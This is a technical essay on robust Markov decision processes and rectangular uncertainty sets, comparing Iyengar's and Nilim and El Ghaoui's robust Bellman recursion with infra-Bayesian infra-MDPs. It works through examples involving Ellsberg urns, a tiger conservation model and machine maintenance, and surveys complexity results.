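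Ceron and Vergopoulos offer a more direct defence. They start with the set of distributions that the evidence allows and count a preference as objectively justified only if every distribution in that set supports it. They then add two axioms about the agent's actual preferences. Consistency requires the agent to follow objectively justified rankings, within limits that avoid the conflict in the urn. Caution applies when the agent strictly prefers an ambiguous plan to one that next period's news will settle. It requires the evidence to support that preference after at least one possible piece of news. An agent that satisfies both axioms and some standard conditions must use the hull of the evidence set.

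Ceron and Vergopoulos's own example shows how much the rectangular hull can lower a bet's value. An urn holds 100 balls in four colours, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. A bet pays $1 if the ball drawn is blue or yellow. The equal numbers make its expected value exactly 50 cents, whatever the proportions. The agent first learns whether the ball is one of red and blue or one of yellow and pink. After either answer, the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, so the worst case is 0 and a sure 50 cents looks better. Under the hull, the bet is worth 0 even before the agent learns anything. Ceron and Vergopoulos regard this as a proper acknowledgement of the ambiguity. But an agent that can bind itself to a plan loses a guaranteed expected value of 50 cents, so the case for the hull seems weak for that agent.

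Hill (2020) rejects the choice, arguing that economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better formalisation removes its conflict with departures from expected utility. Infra-Bayesianism keeps the original set and changes the updating rule.

### How Iyengar used the idea

In an MDP, the information tree is the tree of histories, and each step reveals the next state. Iyengar's sets P(s, a) therefore serve as the sets of one-step-ahead conditionals. Epstein and Schneider had shown that a modeller can choose these sets freely and that each choice generates exactly one rectangular set of priors. This suits robust MDPs, because engineers estimate transition probabilities separately for each state and action.

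The main difference is that an agent in an MDP influences what happens next, so the condition applies to the set 𝒯(π) of each policy π. Suppose that π uses the decision rule d_t at time t, and let 𝒯(d_t) contain all the one-step distributions that this rule and the sets P(s, a) permit. Iyengar's Assumption 1 is that, over N steps,

𝒯(π) = 𝒯(d₀) × 𝒯(d₁) × … × 𝒯(d_{N−1})

Under rectangularity, nature may combine any permitted choice at one step with any permitted choice at the others. The one-step sets alone don't imply this, because a smaller set of distributions over histories could have the same one-step sets but exclude some combinations, as the urn's original set does.

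Iyengar shows this with the same urn in an appendix. He treats it as a process with two transitions, where the first reveals whether the ball is green and the second reveals its colour. The unknown proportion of black balls governs both transitions. Under Assumption 1, Nature could use a different proportion for each transition, as if someone replaced the urn with an independent copy between them. Iyengar calls the resulting beliefs a "very counterintuitive prior". He still thinks the assumption often suits finite-horizon problems, because the sources of ambiguity in different periods are typically independent.

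### Two senses of "rectangular"

Writers on robust MDPs also use the word for a weaker property. A transition table has one row for each pair of a state and an action, and the row gives the probabilities of the next state. An uncertainty set 𝒰 is a set of such tables. It is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product over state-action pairs,

𝒰 = ∏_{(s,a)} 𝒰(s, a)

so that Nature can choose each row without regard to any other. It is s-rectangular if it is a product over states only,

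𝒰 = ∏_s 𝒰(s)

where each member of 𝒰(s) is a complete list of rows for state s, one for each action. Nature's choices in different states are then independent, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

In the machine example, let x be the unknown weekly risk of a breakdown without servicing, and suppose that servicing always cuts this risk to x/3. The rows for "run" and "service" both depend on x, so Nature can't pair a high risk for one with a low risk for the other. Both rows belong to the state "working", so the set is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular. If the same worn part determines both x and the chance that a repair succeeds, the rows of "working" are also linked to those of "broken", and the set isn't s-rectangular either.

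These definitions concern a single table and leave open whether Nature must keep using it. Static Nature chooses one table at the start and uses it throughout, while dynamic Nature may choose again at every visit. Assumption 1 describes dynamic Nature, because it makes the set a product across time as well as across states and actions. Epstein and Schneider's definition also requires independence across time.

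In the tiger model, only the row for doing nothing while the tigers are extant is uncertain, so the set of tables is (s,a)-rectangular. Suppose the tigers have a 0.92 chance of surviving the first year without management. If Nature is static, they have the same chance in the second year, but if Nature is dynamic, the chance can fall to 0.8. The set of distributions over histories that static Nature allows is therefore not rectangular in Epstein and Schneider's sense, even though the set of tables is (s,a)-rectangular. The copolicies of an infra-MDP give the dynamic version.

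Iyengar proves that a stationary policy has the same worst-case discounted value against static and dynamic Nature. An agent with such a policy acts the same way whenever it returns to a state, so dynamic Nature faces the same problem there each time and gains nothing by varying its choice. The difference matters once the agent can use its experience. Past transitions are evidence about future ones if the table is fixed, but not if Nature can choose afresh at each visit. The best policy against static Nature is therefore generally not stationary.

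Which version fits depends on how quickly the unknown quantities change relative to how often the agent returns to them. Iyengar compares two routing problems in which the delays on the links are uncertain. A driver returns to a junction only after a long time, and traffic may well have changed by then, so dynamic Nature is a reasonable model. A data network sends messages through the same node so often that the delays may hardly change between visits. In that case, dynamic Nature can vary the delays more than the real network does.

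## What does rectangularity make easy to compute?

To find the maximin value of a robust MDP directly, an agent would have to compare every policy and, for each one, find the worst distribution over whole histories. Even if Nature had only two distributions to choose from at each step, there would be more than 10^15 possible sequences of choices over 50 steps. Rectangularity lets the agent split this search into small problems, each involving one state, one action and the distribution of the next state.

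### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose the process ends after N steps. Let V_n(h) be the highest expected reward that the agent can guarantee from time n onwards, after a history h that ends in state s. The agent chooses a decision rule d for the current step and a plan π′ for the later ones. Nature chooses a distribution p for the current step and a distribution P′ for everything after it. Write r for the current reward and R′ for the sum of the later ones. Iyengar starts from the definition of the value and rewrites it in steps:

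(1) V_n(h) = max over d, π′ of min over p, P′ of E_p[ r + E_P′[R′] ]

(2) V_n(h) = max over d, π′ of min over p of E_p[ r + min over P′ of E_P′[R′] ]

(3) V_n(h) = max over d of min over p of E_p[ r + V_{n+1}(h, a, s′) ]

(4) V_n(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + V_{n+1}(s′) ]

Only line (2) needs rectangularity, because it moves the minimum over P′ inside the expectation over the next state. In general this can lower the value, because Nature can then choose a different P′ for each next state. Under rectangularity Nature can already do this, so the value stays the same. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, where one unknown proportion governs both steps, the same move lowers the value of "black or green" from 2/3 to 0.

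Line (3) does the same for the agent, which can follow the best continuation after each next state. This needs no new assumption. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the set of policies is already a product, because an agent's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in others. Rectangularity gives Nature's options the same structure.

Line (4) leaves out randomised and history-dependent policies because the agent doesn't need them. If the agent picks its action at random, its guaranteed value is the average of the individual actions' values, because Nature has a separate set P(s, a) for each action. An average can't exceed the best of its terms, so the agent can take the best action instead. The agent can ignore history by backward induction, since the final reward depends only on the final state, so the value one step earlier depends only on the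 state at that time, and so on.

Line (4) is the robust Bellman equation, which replaces the single p in the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimum over P(s, a). An agent can solve it from the last step to the first and record the best action in each state, which gives a deterministic Markov policy. Iyengar proves that no policy guarantees more, even if it uses the whole history or randomises.

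### Value iteration and policy iteration

If the process never ends, there is no last step to start from. The discounted version of the equation has the same unknown function on both sides:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The right-hand side defines the robust Bellman operator, which turns one list of state values into another. If two lists differ by at most δ in every state, then for any fixed action and distribution the right-hand sides differ by at most γδ, and taking the minimum and maximum cannot widen that gap. The operator is therefore a contraction, meaning that each application multiplies the largest difference between two lists by at most γ. So the equation has exactly one solution, and applying the operator repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. This method is called robust value iteration. With γ = 0.9, it cuts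 the error by a factor of 1,000 in 66 rounds.

With finitely many states and actions, the agent can take the maximising action in each state forever, so the best policy is deterministic and stationary. (Infra-MDPs have a stationary optimal policy too.)

Robust policy iteration alternates between computing the current policy's worst-case values and switching each state to the action that looks best given those values. The worst-case values are the largest V that satisfies V(s) ≤ Σ p(s′)[r + γV(s′)] for every state s and every permitted p. Finding this V is a convex optimisation problem because each p contributes one linear constraint, and linear constraints together define a convex region.

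Linear programming doesn't carry over so easily to the robust version. For an ordinary MDP, the optimal values are the smallest V that satisfies V(s) ≥ Σ p(s′)[r + γV(s′)] for every state and action, which is a linear program that standard software can solve. In the robust version, V(s) only has to be at least the minimum of the right-hand side over the permitted p. V satisfies this constraint if the inequality holds for at least one permitted p, so the region of allowed values is a union of half-spaces, which generally isn't convex. Iyengar concluded that linear programming didn't seem to have a tractable robust analogue.

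### Finding the worst distribution

For each state and action, applying the operator requires finding the distribution in P(s, a) that gives the lowest expected value. The difficulty of this inner problem depends on the shape of P(s, a).

Suppose an action leads to one of three states with estimated probabilities q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the states are worth 10, 5 and 0. The expected value is 6.5. Nature can choose any distribution p whose L1 distance from q, the sum of the absolute differences, is at most 0.2. Moving probability from one state to another changes two entries, so Nature can move 0.1 in total. The expected value falls most if Nature moves it from the best state to the worst, which gives p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and an expected value of 5.5. If the limit were above 1, Nature would move all 0.5 from the best state and then take probability from the middle one. To find the worst distribution,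 an algorithm only has to sort the states by value and move probability from the best states to the worst one until it reaches the limit.

Nature behaves differently in a relative-entropy ball, which contains every p with D(p ‖ q) ≤ t. (Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood sets use the same divergence with its arguments in the other order.) The inner problem has one unknown for each state, but Lagrangian duality reduces it to a problem with a single unknown η:

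min over p of E_p[v] = max over η ≥ 0 of { −tη − η log E_q[ exp(−v/η) ] }

At the optimum, p(s) is proportional to q(s) exp(−v(s)/η). Nature reweights all the states smoothly, and shifts more probability to low-value states when η is small. The right-hand side is concave in η, so bisection finds its maximum. In the example with t = 0.03, the best η is about 16.5 and the worst distribution is about (0.39, 0.32, 0.29). The middle state gains a little probability here, but its probability did not change with the L1 ball.

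Iyengar also considers two approximations to the relative-entropy ball. A set based on the chi-squared distance fits inside it, and an L1 ball of radius √(2t) contains it, if the divergence uses natural logarithms. They compare as follows in the example, where S is the number of states.

| Set around q, with t = 0.03 | Worst expected value | Method | Cost for one state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
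| Chi-squared: Σ (p − q)²/q ≤ t | 5.82 | Sort the values, then solve quadratic equations | S log S |
| Relative entropy: D(p ‖ q) ≤ t | 5.52 | Bisection on η | S times the number of bisections |
| L1 ball of radius √(2t) | 5.28 | Sort the values, then shift probability | S log S |

Computing an ordinary expectation takes about S operations. A general polytope requires solving a linear program for every state and action in every round, and Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2021), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, report that generic solvers take time roughly proportional to the fourth power of S in the worst case. They give a nearly linear-time method for weighted L1 balls, which let a modeller weight errors about some states more heavily than errors about others. The method starts at radius zero, where the worst distribution is q, and tracks how the worst distribution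 changes as the radius grows.

Iyengar timed the robust algorithms with chi-squared sets on random problems with ten actions and a discount factor of 0.9. At 500 states, ordinary and robust value iteration both needed about 150 rounds, and the robust version took nearly twice as long. At 2,000 states, the robust version took 650 seconds and the ordinary version took 136. The ratio of the two times stayed below the logarithmic factor he had predicted but was still rising towards it, and he calls these results preliminary.

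Iyengar also compared the robust and ordinary policies on problems in which an agent decides when to stop a random process and collect a reward. With sets at the 95 per cent confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary policy when the estimated probabilities were exactly right, but its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times the ordinary policy's. He suggests that the two policies differ in only a few critical states.

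### Who justified the recursion?

Nilim and El Ghaoui calculate that making the ordinary recursion robust multiplies its computation by a factor of order log(N/ε), where N is the number of steps and ε is the required accuracy. They conclude that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost".

Iyengar bases his claim to have justified the recursion on his criticism of their 2002 report. He objects that their recursion matches his only when each P(s, a) is convex, which rules out a finite list of candidate distributions. He also says they never prove that any policy achieves the recursion's value, and don't discuss how Nature's choices at different times are related.

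Their later conference paper meets most of these objections. It requires only that each set contain probability distributions, and it discusses finite lists. It lets Nature choose separately for each action and time step. It states as a theorem that the recursion gives the exact value of this game and an optimal policy, and refers readers to a 2004 technical report for the proof.

The conference paper's theorem lets Nature choose each state's row from any permitted transition matrix and combine these rows freely. But the paper's likelihood region puts a single bound on the whole matrix for an action, so a matrix with one very unlikely row must keep its other rows close to the observed frequencies. The recursion lets every row deviate at once as far as the bound would allow it to deviate alone. The result is still a valid guarantee because it gives Nature more freedom than the region allows.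 It is the exact worst case only if the rows are independent, which is the condition Iyengar wanted stated. His criticism of the 2002 report therefore still applies in part to the conference paper, although the paper claims a proof.

### Solving the tiger model

To compare the two actions in the tiger model, suppose that each year the conservation group loses 1 if the tigers are extinct, 0.2 if they are extant and it manages them, and 0 if they are extant and it does nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. With losses, the agent minimises and Nature maximises:

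C(s) = min over a of { L(s, a) + γ · max over θ in T(s, a) of Σ_s′ θ(s′) C(s′) }

Extinction is permanent, so C(extinct) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the group always manages, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.06, and its expected loss C satisfies

C = 0.2 + 0.9 (0.06 × 10 + 0.94 C)

which gives C = 0.74/0.154 ≈ 4.81. If it never manages and the yearly risk is always x, then

C = 0.9 (10x + (1 − x) C)

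and so C = 9x/(0.1 + 0.9x). This is about 6.43 at x = 0.2 and 4.19 at x = 0.08. Nature picks 0.2 because extinction is worse for the group than survival. The robust choice is to manage, since 4.81 is less than 6.43. The group can also check that a single year off doesn't pay. Doing nothing this year and managing from then on costs 0.9 (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.81) ≈ 5.26 in the worst case.

The recursion must include the immediate loss L(s, a). Otherwise, only the final year's loss would count in a finite-horizon problem, and managing would appear to add no loss in any earlier year. With L included, the robust choice is to do nothing if only one or two years remain and later losses don't count, because managing adds a loss of 0.2, which is more than the loss it prevents by lowering the risk. If three or more years remain, the robust choice is to manage.

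Managing is better whenever x is above about 0.103, so a group that assumed the midpoint of 0.14 would also manage. The two approaches disagree if the cost of managing rises to 0.4 a year. Managing then has an expected loss of about 6.10, while doing nothing has an expected loss of about 5.58 at the midpoint and 6.43 in the worst case. The midpoint group would therefore stop managing, and the robust group would continue.

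### Static and dynamic Nature

These figures are the same whether the risk can change every year or stays fixed at an unknown level, because static and dynamic Nature do equal harm to a stationary policy. This result, Iyengar's Lemma 3, also follows from the theory of ordinary MDPs. Once the policy is fixed, Nature faces an ordinary MDP, which Grand-Clément calls the adversarial MDP. In each state, Nature picks a permitted distribution for each of the agent's actions and collects the agent's losses. This MDP has a deterministic stationary solution, which is a single transition table that Nature uses forever and that static Nature can also choose.

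Lemma 3 lets a modeller use the robust Bellman equation even when the true table never changes. Over a finite horizon, an agent may follow a policy that changes with time, and dynamic Nature can then do more harm than static Nature. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that, for discounted costs, the difference between the two optimal values shrinks in proportion to γ^N as the number of steps N grows.

Iyengar's view that the best policy against static Nature isn't stationary needs qualifying if the agent aims to maximise its guaranteed value. When the set is (s,a)-rectangular and closed, static Nature can choose a table in which every row solves the inner problem at the optimal values. The ordinary Bellman equation for that table has the same solution as the robust one, so no policy, even one that learns, can achieve more than the maximin value under it. In the tiger model, every policy has an expected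 loss of at least 4.81 if the risk without management is fixed at 0.2. Learning can still help when the true table is milder than the worst one, but that doesn't raise the guaranteed value.

### When it helps to randomise

A deterministic policy is enough when Nature can choose each action's distribution separately. Nature has less freedom in an s-rectangular set, where its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Ho and colleagues explain that Nature chooses after seeing the agent's action in an (s,a)-rectangular model, but in an s-rectangular model it knows only the state and the policy when it chooses. They credit Le Tallec (2007) and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with showing that the best policy in an s-rectangular model may have to randomise.

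Suppose an agent has two actions and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a good state. The first action reaches it with probability x and the second with probability 1 − x, where x can be anything from 0 to 1. Nature sets x to 0 if the agent always takes the first action and to 1 if it always takes the second, so both deterministic policies are worth 0. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose its action, it reaches the good state with probability x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2, whatever x is. This is the same hedge as tossing a coin to choose a colour in Ellsberg's two-colour urn. The hedge would fail in an (s,a)-rectangular model, where Nature could prevent both actions from reaching the good state.

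With an s-rectangular set, the agent gains from randomising only when Nature can't make every action as bad as possible at the same time. For example, if servicing a machine always cuts its breakdown risk to a third, the highest risk is worst whether or not the agent services it. Nature therefore chooses that risk whatever the agent does, and randomising doesn't help.

The robust Bellman equation for s-rectangular sets lets the agent choose a probability d(a) for each action. Nature answers with a list of distributions p_a, one for each action:

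V(s) = max over d of min over (p_a) in P(s) of Σ_a d(a) Σ_s′ p_a(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here P(s) is the set of permitted lists in state s. Grand-Clément proves that if these sets are convex and closed, some stationary policy is optimal even among policies that use the whole history. Under the same conditions, the agent gets the same value whether it or Nature commits first. The usual minimax theorems don't give this directly, because the total reward generally isn't concave in the policy and convex in the transition table, as they require. For fixed values V, however, the one-step expression above is linear in each side's choice, so a minimax theorem applies in each state. Rectangularity then lets Grand-Clément combine the solutions for each state into one policy and one table.

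The convexity condition matters here, although it didn't for (s,a)-rectangular sets. Suppose that x in the two-action example must be 0 or 1 and never changes, and that the agent faces the choice repeatedly. A coin toss still guarantees 1/2 at every visit. But the first outcome reveals x, so the agent can succeed at every later visit by taking the better action. No stationary policy guarantees that much. If Nature can also choose values between 0 and 1, it sets x to 1/2, which makes both actions equally good and leaves the agent nothing useful to learn.

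S-rectangular problems take more work to solve, because an algorithm can't find the worst distribution for each action separately. Ho and colleagues handle L1 sets in which all the actions in a state share one allowance. Take two actions that both have the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the values 10, 5 and 0 used above, with a shared allowance of 0.2. Against a deterministic policy, Nature uses the whole allowance on the chosen action and lowers its value to 5.5. Against a policy that chooses between the actions with a fair coin, Nature can lower the expected value only to 6. An algorithm can find this value by guessing a value u and computing how much of the allowance Nature needs to lower every action's value to u. Each action here requires (6.5 − u)/5, so the two together use exactly 0.2 when u = 6. Bisection on u turns the joint problem into a series of separate problems for the individual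 actions, and the running time stays close to linear in the number of states and actions.

Ho and colleagues combine this with partial policy iteration, which evaluates early policies roughly and later ones more precisely. Several simpler shortcuts can cycle forever on some problems, because errors in the evaluation step can cause errors in the improvement step. Ho and colleagues avoid this by shrinking the permitted error each round to less than γ times its previous value. They prove that the method converges for both kinds of rectangular set, and in their experiments it was many orders of magnitude faster than value iteration with a linear programming solver.

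### How hard are rectangular problems?

Convergence at rate γ doesn't determine how much arithmetic an exact solution takes. The strongest common standard is a strongly polynomial algorithm, in which the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the size of the problem (the number of states, actions and constraints), not on how many digits the probabilities have. Such algorithms have existed for ordinary MDPs with any fixed discount factor since 2005, and began to appear for robust MDPs in 2026.

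Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* that, for a fixed discount factor, robust policy iteration runs in strongly polynomial time on (s,a)-rectangular sets that limit the largest change in any one probability. Asadi, Montaseri and Chatterjee (2026) extended the result to L1 balls in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets*. They also showed that the hard part is evaluating a fixed policy. If a subroutine does this, policy iteration is strongly polynomial for any closed set, but they proved that the evaluation is hard for some other distance measures. For polytopes, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that checking whether a fixed deterministic policy guarantees a given value takes polynomial time.

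In *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) then supplied the linear program that Iyengar had thought out of reach. Their program encodes a finite sequence of policy-iteration steps instead of trying to make his constraints convex, and its solution gives the optimal values and identifies every optimal stationary policy. It covers (s,a)-rectangular sets defined by linear constraints, and its size is polynomial when the discount factor is fixed. They also give strongly polynomial algorithms for intervals, weighted L1 balls and balls in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between states.

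This approach has three known limits. Any linear program can be rewritten as a robust MDP of this kind, so a strongly polynomial algorithm for the whole class would solve a famous open problem about linear programming. If the discount factor is part of the input, an equally compact linear program would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs for which no such algorithm is known. And an s-rectangular problem with rational data can have an irrational optimal value, which no linear program with rational data can produce exactly. Numerical methods can still approximate that value as closely as needed.

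According to *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025), (s,a)-rectangular models correspond to stochastic games with perfect information, in which the players move in turn, and s-rectangular models correspond to general zero-sum stochastic games. Players in these general games may move simultaneously and often randomize when they do, which fits the result that an agent may need to randomize in an s-rectangular model.

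All these results rely heavily on the discount factor γ, which makes the operator a contraction. That factor is missing when the goal is to maximize the long-run average reward per step, for example in a factory or network that runs indefinitely. One solution is to find a Blackwell optimal policy, which is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 and also has the best average reward. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) shows that solving one discounted problem with a discount factor above a certain threshold is enough to find such a policy, and extends the method to robust MDPs. However, the threshold may be very close to 1, where value iteration converges slowly.

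*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how much data an agent needs for this criterion. It gives finite-sample guarantees for both (s,a)- and s-rectangular sets, with distances that include relative entropy, total variation and Wasserstein. It assumes weak communication, which roughly means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy.

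## Is an infra-MDP just a rectangular robust MDP?

The answer is yes for an agent that knows the model and only has to plan. A finite crisp infra-MDP is an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP with dynamic Nature, whose choices may depend on the whole history. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) name robust MDPs as the basis of their approach. The two literatures differ mainly in where their uncertainty sets come from and how they are used.

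### Matching the definitions

We can build a robust MDP from an infra-MDP by keeping the same states, actions and discount factor, setting P(s, a) = T(s, a), and using −L(s, a) as the reward. The two models agree if every policy has the same set of possible distributions over histories in both.

Suppose policy π picks action a after history h with probability π(a | h), and Nature follows a copolicy σ. A history that runs s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to s_N then has probability

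∏_t π(a_t | h_t) · σ(h_t, a_t)(s_{t+1})

where h_t is the part of the history before action a_t. Iyengar starts from one-step distributions instead. After each history h_t, the next action and next state have a joint distribution of the form

p(a, s′) = π(a | h_t) · p_a(s′), with p_a ∈ P(s_t, a)

Under Assumption 1, 𝒯(π) consists of all products of such one-step distributions, with a free choice at every step. Setting p_a = σ(h_t, a) turns his product into the one above and his condition p_a ∈ P(s_t, a) into the rule that defines a copolicy. The members of 𝒯(π) are therefore exactly the distributions that copolicies give.

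The one small mismatch is that when the agent's policy is Markov, Iyengar lets Nature's choice depend only on the time and the current state, which gives a smaller set of distributions. The worst case is the same, because under a Markov policy the future depends on the past only through the current state, so Nature can't make the outcome worse by using earlier history.

Converting a robust MDP to an infra-MDP takes slightly more work. Iyengar allows sets that aren't convex and rewards that depend on the next state, while an infra-MDP needs credal sets and a loss L(s, a). A modeller can replace each P(s, a) with its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it. The modeller can also record the latest transition in the state, apply the loss one step later, and divide it by γ to offset the extra discounting. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán,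 2026) distinguishes models that are the same object under two names from models connected by a theorem that preserves values and solutions. By that standard, a finite infra-MDP is a robust MDP under another name, while converting a robust MDP to an infra-MDP is an exact reduction.

### Why the convex hull changes nothing

Infra-Bayesianism takes convex hulls at two levels. The sets T(s, a) are convex, and so are the sets of distributions over whole histories. An environment is a rule that gives the distribution of the next observation after each history and action, so each copolicy of an infra-MDP defines one. A set E of environments generates a crisp causal law, which assigns to each policy π the credal set

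Λ(π) = closed convex hull of { μ^π : μ ∈ E }

where μ^π is the distribution over histories when π meets μ.

The hull leaves worst-case values unchanged because a mixture can't have a higher expected loss than the worst of its members. Adding limits of distributions doesn't raise the maximum either. If the total loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, two histories that agree for the first n steps differ in loss by at most γ^n, so a small enough change in the distribution changes the expected loss only slightly. *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets* proves that some member of a credal set always attains the maximum for a continuous loss.

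In an infra-MDP, taking the hull over histories adds no distributions. Suppose Nature tosses a coin at the start and then follows either σ₁ or σ₂. After history h and action a, the next state's distribution is the average of σ₁(h, a) and σ₂(h, a), weighted by each copolicy's probability of being in use given h. Both distributions belong to T(s, a), which is convex, so their average does too. A single copolicy that always chooses this average gives the same distribution over histories.

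With static Nature, taking a hull over transition tables can matter. Grand-Clément notes that the hull never changes the worst-case value of a fixed stationary policy in an s-rectangular model, but it can change the best value an agent can guarantee. In the earlier example where x is always 0 or always 1, mixing distributions over histories means Nature tosses a coin once and keeps the result, so the agent can still learn x. Mixing the tables also allows x = 1/2, which leaves the agent nothing useful to learn.

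### A stationary policy is enough

The main planning result for infra-MDPs is Proposition 1, which *Proof section to Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* credits to Appel and Kosoy. Under this proposition, every crisp infra-MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1 has a stationary optimal policy. The robust Bellman equation gives the same conclusion through a contraction argument, whereas Appel and Kosoy's proof improves a policy one time step at a time.

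Take any policy π and a time n. Let π′ follow π for n steps and then switch to a policy that is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. The worst-case loss of π is

max over the first n steps of E[ (1 − γ) Σ_{t<n} γ^t L(s_t, a_t) + γ^n W(h_n) ]

Here W(h_n) is the worst-case loss of the rest of π after history h_n, counted from time n. Switching doesn't affect the first n losses and can't raise W(h_n) for any h_n, so the maximum can't rise.

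If we start with an optimal policy and make the switch at times 0, 1, 2 and so on, we get a policy that always takes, in each state, the first action of the chosen optimal policy from that state, so it is stationary. It is also optimal, because each switch preserves the optimal value and anything that happens after step n changes the total loss by at most γ^n.

This proof relies on the formula for the worst-case loss, which comes from the identity

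E_{Λ(π)}[loss] = E_{Λ(π_n)}[ E_{Λ(hπ)}[loss] ]

Each E is a worst-case expectation, π_n is the policy for the first n steps, and hπ is its continuation after history h. This is Epstein and Schneider's recursion with losses instead of utilities. It holds for infra-MDPs because a copolicy can assign a response to each history separately.

The proof section states the identity for every crisp causal law, which is too general. A law with two environments gives a counterexample. Both environments begin with a fair random bit. In one, the second bit repeats the first, and in the other it is the opposite. The agent loses 1 if the second bit is 1, which has probability 1/2 in both environments and so in every mixture of them. The left side of the identity is therefore 1/2. On the right side, Nature can choose an environment after seeing the first bit. It picks the opposite environment after a 0 and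 the repeating one after a 1, so the second bit is always 1 and the right side equals 1. The law isn't rectangular, because neither environment nor any mixture of the two makes the second bit certain to be 1.

Proposition 1 is unaffected because it only concerns infra-MDPs. But the example shows that infra-MDPs are a special kind of crisp causal law, and that an agent with a more general law can't always plan backwards one step at a time.

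### Nature as a player

Both models can also be read as a zero-sum stochastic game between the agent and Nature. At each step, the agent sees the state s and chooses an action a. Nature sees s and a and chooses a distribution θ from T(s, a). The agent then loses L(s, a), Nature gains the same amount, and the next state is drawn from θ.

Grand-Clément turns this into a game with alternating moves by adding a state for each pair (s, a), where Nature moves. One step of the MDP then takes two moves, so the game discounts each move by √γ. If every T(s, a) is a polytope, Nature needs only its corners, because a linear function on a polytope has a maximum at a corner. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) makes the same point about polyhedral sets in robust MDPs. In the tiger model, Nature therefore needs only two moves when the group does nothing, setting the risk to 0.08 or to 0.2.

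To choose well, Nature has to consider all future losses. Let C(s′) be the worst-case discounted loss from s′ onwards when the agent plays optimally. Nature's best choice is

θ* = a member of T(s, a) that maximises Σ_s′ θ(s′) C(s′)

C(s′) has to include all later losses, not just the smallest loss the agent can incur at the next step. Suppose Nature can send the agent either to a state where it loses 0.5 once and nothing afterwards, or to a state where it loses 0.1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the total losses are 0.5 and 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. A Nature that looked only one step ahead would choose the first state, though the second does twice as much harm. In the tiger model, Nature would make the same choice either way, because extinction is worse for the group both next year and in the long run.

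The game and the infra-MDP also differ in what the players see. Grand-Clément notes that players in a stochastic game can normally observe each other's past moves and randomise their own. In an infra-MDP, the agent sees the next state but not the distribution it came from. This difference doesn't affect planning with discounted losses, because both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and depend only on the current state of the game. But it matters when an agent has to learn the sets T(s, a) from experience. Appel and Kosoy consider it unnatural to assume that the agent can observe Nature's choices, so learning algorithms that rely on this assumption don't solve their problem.

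### Different reasons for using a set

A typical robust MDP starts from an estimate. Iyengar supposes that the true transition probabilities never change and surrounds each estimated distribution q with a relative-entropy ball, D(p ‖ q) ≤ t. For a confidence level such as 95 per cent, he sets

t = c / (2n)

where n is the number of observations of that state and action, and c is the matching quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are states. With two states, c is about 3.84. Fifty weeks of records give a radius of 0.038, and 5,000 weeks give 0.00038. As data accumulate, the ball shrinks towards a point and the robust MDP approaches an ordinary MDP.

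More records wouldn't remove the range in the tiger model, because the range comes from connectivity that keeps changing. An infra-Bayesian agent may learn which of several infra-MDPs is true, but even the true one can leave some behaviour undetermined.

According to Appel and Kosoy, most reinforcement learning research on robust MDPs assumes that each uncertainty set is a ball in some metric or divergence, and that the agent trains on the MDP at the centre of these balls. Appel and Kosoy drop both assumptions. The assumptions suit an agent that trains in a simulator and then works in a slightly different physical environment. But they require an accurate simulator, and Appel and Kosoy want the agent to learn directly from the real world.

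One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the people around it are much harder to predict, and their behaviour may depend on what the robot did earlier. An infra-MDP can use a single distribution where the robot understands what will happen and a wide set where people are involved. If the robot knows nothing about the effect of an action, T(s, a) can contain every distribution over next states.

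This difference is one of practice, not mathematics. Iyengar's theorems don't require the sets to be balls or to come from data, so a robust MDP could describe the household robot equally well.

### Merging states

An agent can also use these sets to simplify a model that is too large to work with. Suppose an MDP has a huge set of states S, and a map c sends each state to one of a smaller number of merged states. Let c∗p be the distribution over merged states that results from p, so that

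(c∗p)(y) = Σ p(s′), summed over all s′ with c(s′) = y

The coarse infra-MDP then has the transition map

T̃(x, a) = closed convex hull of { c∗P( · | s, a) : c(s) = x }

Each original state in x contributes one distribution, and the hull includes all their mixtures.

Suppose a machine is new, worn or broken, and its owner can't tell a new machine from a worn one. The owner runs the machine without servicing it and replaces it whenever it breaks. Each week the state changes as follows.

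| Current state | New next week | Worn next week | Broken next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Worn | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Broken | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Merging "new" and "worn" into "working" gives two distributions over the merged states, with breakdown probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2. The credal set for a working machine therefore contains every breakdown probability from 0.05 to 0.2.

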